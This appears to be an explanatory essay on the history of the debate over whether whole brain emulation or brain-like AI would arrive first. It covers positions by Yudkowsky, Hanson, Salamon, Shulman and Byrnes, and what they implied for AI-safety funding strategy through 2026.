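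In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model could not form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September, researchers at Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon used it to play *Doom*, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported.

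Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a fly's brain turning what it senses into action. A version that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained too heavily on one song and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, or used machine learning to change the connectome itself. In those cases the fly model was getting help from ordinary AI while contributing little to it.

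Work on larger brains is at a much earlier stage. Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it, such as a piece of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, according to the Allen Institute. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron five to ten times fewer connections than a real one has.

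Scanning has improved faster than recording. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome could take 17 years, and that human proofreading alone could cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, partly because new software from Google cuts the proofreading roughly eightyfold. Recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain still isn't possible, so researchers will have to infer much of the activity from structure and molecules, as davidad proposed.

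Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years. He suggests the late 2040s for a human, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve anyone's memories or personality. Emulation looked safe because it could faithfully copy a trusted person. Such a copy would take even longer, leaving more time for someone to build brain-like AI first.

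### Deep learning came first

By late 2026 AI systems could do skilled work in programming, mathematics and science, while nobody had emulated even a fly. These systems came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on enormous amounts of data. Yudkowsky was right that capable AI would come before emulation. But its developers did not need detailed models of neurons or an account of how the cortex learns, so the brain research that he expected to produce it played little part. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still listed AI based on the workings of the human brain among the possible results of emulation.

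Brain research may deserve more credit for AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces AI to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical devices that are either on or off. According to Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, the layout of the visual cortex later led to convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter across a whole image. The brain's successive stages of visual processing also suggested that networks should have many layers.

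If these borrowings make deep learning brain-like, a little knowledge of the brain was enough to build capable AI, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument requires. But it was much less knowledge than the argument assumes, and it didn't come from attempts to copy a brain. McCulloch and Pitts wrote 43 years before the first worm connectome. It is reasonable to call deep learning a distant descendant of neuroscience, but that does not show that emulation research speeds up AI.

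Deep learning also counts against Yudkowsky's claim that engineers understand a natural phenomenon by the time they duplicate it. Developers can train a language model without being able to fully explain how it works. Somebody might therefore train a working model on brain data without learning how it works, although the doubts about whether it was really a copy would remain.

Hanson's record is also mixed. He stressed that a mind depends heavily on how much it has learned, and language models did have to be trained on most of the internet before they became useful. But he expected emulation to be the most likely way to get the content of human heads into computers, and much of that content turned out to be in text. His bet that cells would be easier to replace than brains has done badly so far. AI developers have found substitutes for much of what human brains do, while neuroscientists still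 lack satisfactory models of the cells in a worm.

Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he did not expect language models to lead to AGI. If he is right, brain-like AI could still matter, and so could whether it arrives before emulation. But language models have become much more capable since then. Even in 2023, the open questions at the end of the dialogue on davidad's plan included the worry that uploading research would also lead to dangerous brain-like AI, with the comment that short AI timelines had potentially made this worry moot.

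## What the argument meant for strategy at the Singularity Institute and MIRI

The Singularity Institute had to take a position on emulation when nobody knew which approach would produce capable AI. Its researchers mostly hoped emulations would come first. It was harder to decide whether to fund work to speed emulation up, because the same money might also speed up brain-like AI.

### Hopes for emulation, 2009 to 2011

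In an informal poll at a workshop the Institute held after its 2009 Singularity Summit, an annual conference, the vast majority of participants said that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI (Salamon 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*). One participant reported that almost everyone there hoped uploads would arrive before AGI, including Yudkowsky, Hanson and everybody from the Institute. The exceptions were people who were trying to build AGI and were not working on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky hoped emulation would come first even though he had been arguing for two years that it probably wouldn't.

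In 2010 a LessWrong contributor argued that people worried about AI should promote emulation as a hedge, because copying minds looked simpler than designing a Friendly AI. The post compared two scenarios. In one, scientists build an AI they believe is friendly, evaluate it as well as they can and connect it to the Internet. In the other, they upload a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and business people, and if a few turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can stop them. The contributor also thought ordinary people would understand the danger of a powerful sociopath more easily than that of an AI with badly specified goals.

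Some readers replied that emulation would come too late even with more funding. Another pointed out that quite a few people already worked on emulation and very few on Friendly AI, so an extra dollar would do more good there.

Carl Shulman, then at the Institute, wrote that the Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed that it would probably be better if emulations came before de novo AI, though further analysis could easily change that view. One advantage was that emulation is close to all-or-nothing. Developers of de novo AI can trade safety for speed, while an emulation that works at all will have roughly the motives of the person it copies.

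But Shulman thought it much less clear that speeding up emulation was the best use of money. The theory needed for safe AI might be harder to rush than institutions for managing emulations, which would be a reason to start on the theory first. Or those institutions might need decades to build political influence. The scanning and neuroscience behind emulation might also produce powerful AI well before they produced an emulation, in which case faster scanning would mostly mean earlier AI, and more of it brain-like. Shulman credited this spillover worry to people like Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, and did not mention Yudkowsky.

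He was also unsure how well a world of emulations would turn out. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but they might also make global coordination easier.

Shulman's colleague Anna Salamon presented their joint work in a talk. The transcript is undated, but she probably gave the talk at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose website posted her abstract that June. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon treats emulation as a temporary stage. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster, so emulations would lead either to AGI or to a lasting halt in research. She thought that passing through this stage would probably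 improve humanity's chances.

Her main reason was that emulations would have more time to think. The United States built an atomic bomb four years before any other country. If a project had a similar lead in emulation and enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. They would also find AI experiments easier to monitor, because faster computers would speed up the emulations along with the AI programs, so the programs would not seem any faster to them.

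Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Of emulation's three inputs, she thought hardware would be hard to influence. She thought computational neuroscience (neuron modelling) was the most likely bottleneck, so funding might make the most difference there. But all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, and she did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. She concluded that accelerating emulation was "at least worth investigating".

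In her talk, she mentions Yudkowsky only for his joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. She does not credit him with the worry about brain-like AI, and her abstract does not mention that worry. This is weak evidence that she and Shulman reached it independently, since they worked with Yudkowsky and could have heard it from him in conversation.

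### Why the order does not settle the funding

Someone can believe brain-like AI will come before emulation and still favour funding emulation, if the funding would reverse the order. To see when it would, suppose that, starting from the invented dates given earlier, a large push brings emulation forward by five years and, through spillover, brain-like AI by three.

| Invented case | Emulation arrives | Brain-like AI arrives | Result |
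|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart, no push | 2060 | 2045 | Brain-like AI first by 15 years |
| Far apart, with the push | 2055 | 2042 | Brain-like AI first by 13 years |
| Close together, no push | 2046 | 2045 | Brain-like AI first by 1 year |
| Close together, with the push | 2041 | 2042 | Emulation first by 1 year |

If a push brings emulation forward by five years and brain-like AI forward by three, emulation gains two years on brain-like AI. The push therefore puts emulation first only if brain-like AI would otherwise have arrived less than two years ahead. If the gap is larger, brain-like AI, the dangerous system, still arrives first, and everyone has three fewer years to prepare for it.

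Nobody knows how large the gap is, so a funder has to weigh two cases. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the gap is small enough for the push to reverse the order, and a 95% chance that the push only loses three years of preparation. The push is then worthwhile only if getting emulation first is worth more than nineteen times as much as those three years. It might be, if people would otherwise have almost no chance of making AI safe. But if there is no spillover, a failed push wastes only money. The size of the spillover therefore matters as much as which technology comes first.

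In his blog post "Bad Emulation Advance", Hanson considers which of emulation's inputs should arrive last. He feared a surprise emulation if neuron modelling finished last, which is a reason to fund modelling early. But modelling is also the work most likely to reveal how the brain learns, so anyone who shares Yudkowsky's worry would rather leave it until scanners and computers are ready, and then finish it quickly. Salamon's suggestion has the same problem, because she thought money would help most in computational neuroscience.

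### The 2011 workshop

After the 2011 summit, the Institute held another workshop, which lasted two days, and published a short report on it. Participants gave a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, whether or not its builders had tried to make it friendly. According to the report, brain-like AI was likely to arrive before emulation. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation-related technology, though the report states that the exercise had many shortcomings as a way of collecting expert opinion.

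Timing was the deciding consideration. Participants thought that a push on emulation would, if anything, bring some kind of machine superintelligence sooner, and that less time to prepare generally meant a worse chance of a good outcome. This concern is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't depend on all of it. Someone who expected emulation to come first could still share the concern, because emulations would themselves go on to build AI.

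A reader questioned the report's claim about whether brain-like AI or brain emulations would come first. The reader argued that an engineer with models of neurons is about as far from brain-like AI as an engineer with transistors is from ordinary AI. Someone replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, that the brain offers an example of how to connect them, and that researchers could simulate its simpler subsystems first.

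Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, pointed out that an argument from timing also implies that people should not accelerate de novo AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, agreed and said that two of its papers already recommended this explicitly: Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, and "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Muehlhauser had written with Salamon. The general policy was to speed up research that makes AI safer relative to research that makes it more powerful. The Institute's strategy on this point clearly drew on Yudkowsky's work.

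Dai took the policy further than the Institute did. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, because he thought it helped unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. Within Friendly AI, the only safe topics he could see were ethics and the philosophy of philosophy, and neither could use much money. He knew less about emulation but guessed that it offered more research with little spillover. The Institute might therefore have looked for and funded the parts of emulation that contribute least to brain-like AI, instead of rejecting emulation as a whole.

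Another commenter asked what emulation would change, since emulated researchers could speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI. Dai replied that Friendly AI is much harder to build than ordinary AI, so a Friendly AI project that starts before emulation needs a large advantage in people and computers to win. Dai thought a race to control the first emulations would be fairer, and that a small lead might be enough to win it. The winner would also have little reason to rush into building AI, and could think about it for as long as they liked.

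The Institute supported work on decision theory rather than brain imaging. Someone familiar with its thinking explained that, of the problems relevant to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky considered decision theory among the best for how much it helped safety relative to dangerous AI. It also gave future researchers practice and let the Institute show technical skill. Yudkowsky's judgement mattered, but he was comparing problems within Friendly AI, and none of these reasons depended on his forecast about emulation.

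Muehlhauser said in 2012 that researchers at the Institute and in Oxford had spent thousands of hours talking about strategy and had published almost none of what they discussed. He expected much of it to appear in the book Nick Bostrom was writing, which came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom's book describes brain-like AI as a risk of promoting emulation, and suggests that it might be less safe than either an emulation or a de novo AI. Bostrom adds that a world that reached emulation first would have to survive both emulation and the later arrival of AI. He thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for someone who was very pessimistic about making AI safe, did not worry much about brain-like AI, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The invented dates illustrate the last condition, since money can change which arrives first only when the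 gap is small.

### Byrnes and the case for connectomics

Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that brain-like AI would precede emulation, but he wants more funding for maps of the brain's wiring, called connectomes. He thinks that human intelligence comes mostly from a fairly uniform learning method in the cortex, and human kindness from innate drives elsewhere in the brain. Those drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own peculiar function, such as keeping track of loneliness. Laboratories describe about ten more of these groups in detail each year, so they would need centuries to finish. A connectome would help them choose which groups to study.

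Byrnes thinks somebody will work out the learning method anyway, because developers need it to build AGI, but that nobody will understand compassion in time unless someone deliberately funds the research, because developers can build AGI without it. He also expects a complete connectome to add little to what is known about the cortex, since neuroscientists have already written tens of thousands of papers about the mouse cortex alone, and a connectome records the state of an animal's brain at one moment, not how it learns.

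This is the kind of low-spillover research that Dai thought might exist. But Byrnes wants connectomes to learn how to give a brain-like AI human social instincts, not to make emulation come first. Connectomes alone wouldn't make emulation come first if neuron modelling is the bottleneck. In his proposal, Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's forecast and tries to make the outcome less bad.

### The dispute in 2026

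The Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful states Yudkowsky's worry most fully. Its author, who once co-wrote a mathematical paper for MIRI, fears that AI developers would use ordinary machine learning to improve whatever partial brain models an emulation project produced. For example, a team that could emulate a mouse would plan to move on to larger animals and eventually people, but somebody else could take the model of the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it to do something useful.

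One reader replied that this hardly matters now, because AI companies make their systems more capable without help from neuroscience. The author answered that emulations are supposed to rescue humanity by doing something existing AI cannot. If brains have no such ability, emulating them would not rescue humanity. If they do, a successful project must put that ability into a computer, and will probably have put much of it there before the emulation is finished.

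The dilemma is persuasive against anyone who wants emulations because they would be cleverer than AI, but less so against people who want them because they would be trustworthy. An emulation with no special abilities could still be worth having if people could rely on its motives but not on an AI's.

Byrnes agreed with the essay about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but disagreed about connectomes. The author thought that publishing a whole-brain map, which would include the cortex, would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. Byrnes replied that nobody can publish useful safety research while refusing even the smallest risk of advancing AI, and that the author's own paper for MIRI did not meet that standard. The author agreed and said the paper probably should not have been published.

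They also disagree about how much time there is. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away. By the author's rough numbers, shortening a thirty-year pause in AI development to twenty-eight years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of making AI safe within ten years. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come sooner and doubts that governments can stop basic research for long. If a pause would add less time, there is less to lose by risking some of it.

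Both think emulation research could matter a great deal. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), djbinder argues that it will hardly matter either way. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and the sum is small compared with existing neuroscience spending. If that is roughly right, a donor giving that much can almost ignore the spillover into AI. But the estimate is an average, and the worry is about a rare discovery that would bring AGI forward by years.

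The benefits are equally doubtful, according to the post. Even if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow and helped with the work, a human emulation would take at least six months and more realistically over a year, because growing neurons, scanning a mouse as a test and then scanning a person all take time. Each emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 top-end AI chips. An emulation using 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour to run and could think at most about five times as fast as a person. Its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled employee's.

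These estimates greatly weaken the plan in Salamon's talk. With a speedup of five rather than a thousand, a four-year lead gives emulated researchers twenty years to work on safety instead of four thousand. Faster chips might increase the speedup, but according to the post, emulations would probably still be limited by how quickly thousands of chips can exchange signals.

It finds only one situation in which emulations might be important: a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI that lasts long enough for someone to build them. Speeding up emulation then helps only if the moratorium collapses just before the first emulation would otherwise have been ready. Suppose that emulations take *T* months to build, that funding saves Δ months, and that the moratorium has the same chance of collapsing every month. The probability that the saved time makes the difference is at most about Δ/(*eT*), where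 *e* is roughly 2.718. With *T* = 12 and Δ = 0.3, that is about 0.9%.

The post lowers this to 0.3%, since the moratorium is unlikely to last for exactly the least convenient length of time. It puts the chance that such a moratorium happens and emulations are useful at 1%, and assumes that getting them in time would then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million. All of the inputs are guesses, and the 1% matters most, because somebody who thought such a moratorium quite likely would get a far larger number.

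MIRI now campaigns for a moratorium of this kind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has also said that humanity should use the time to make people more intelligent, so they have a better chance of solving the problem. Others who want a halt often suggest using the time to develop uploading.

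Yudkowsky's low opinion of emulation has therefore been mostly about feasibility. In 2009 he hoped for uploads but thought researchers would probably get something worse on the way to them. He also sees little value in an upload that cannot learn. A halt would remove the competition from ordinary AI and give emulation the decades it seems to need. But it would also make spillover more important, because AI companies could no longer make the same discoveries first. The 2026 essay warns that emulation research could then become a way of doing AGI research during the pause.
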